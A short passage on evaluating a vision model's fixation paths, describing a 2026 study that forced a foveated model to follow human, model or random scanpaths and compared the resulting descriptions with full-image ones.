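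A direct way to test a model's fixation path is to make the model follow a different one. *Why We Look Where We Look* (2026) forced a model with eye-like vision to fixate where people, other models or a random process had looked. It then compared each description the model wrote with the one it wrote when it received the whole picture in sharp detail. This measures how useful a path is to the model, whatever the path's source. Researchers still have to change the picture at a particular fixation to find out whether the answer used what was there, just as they replace a crop.
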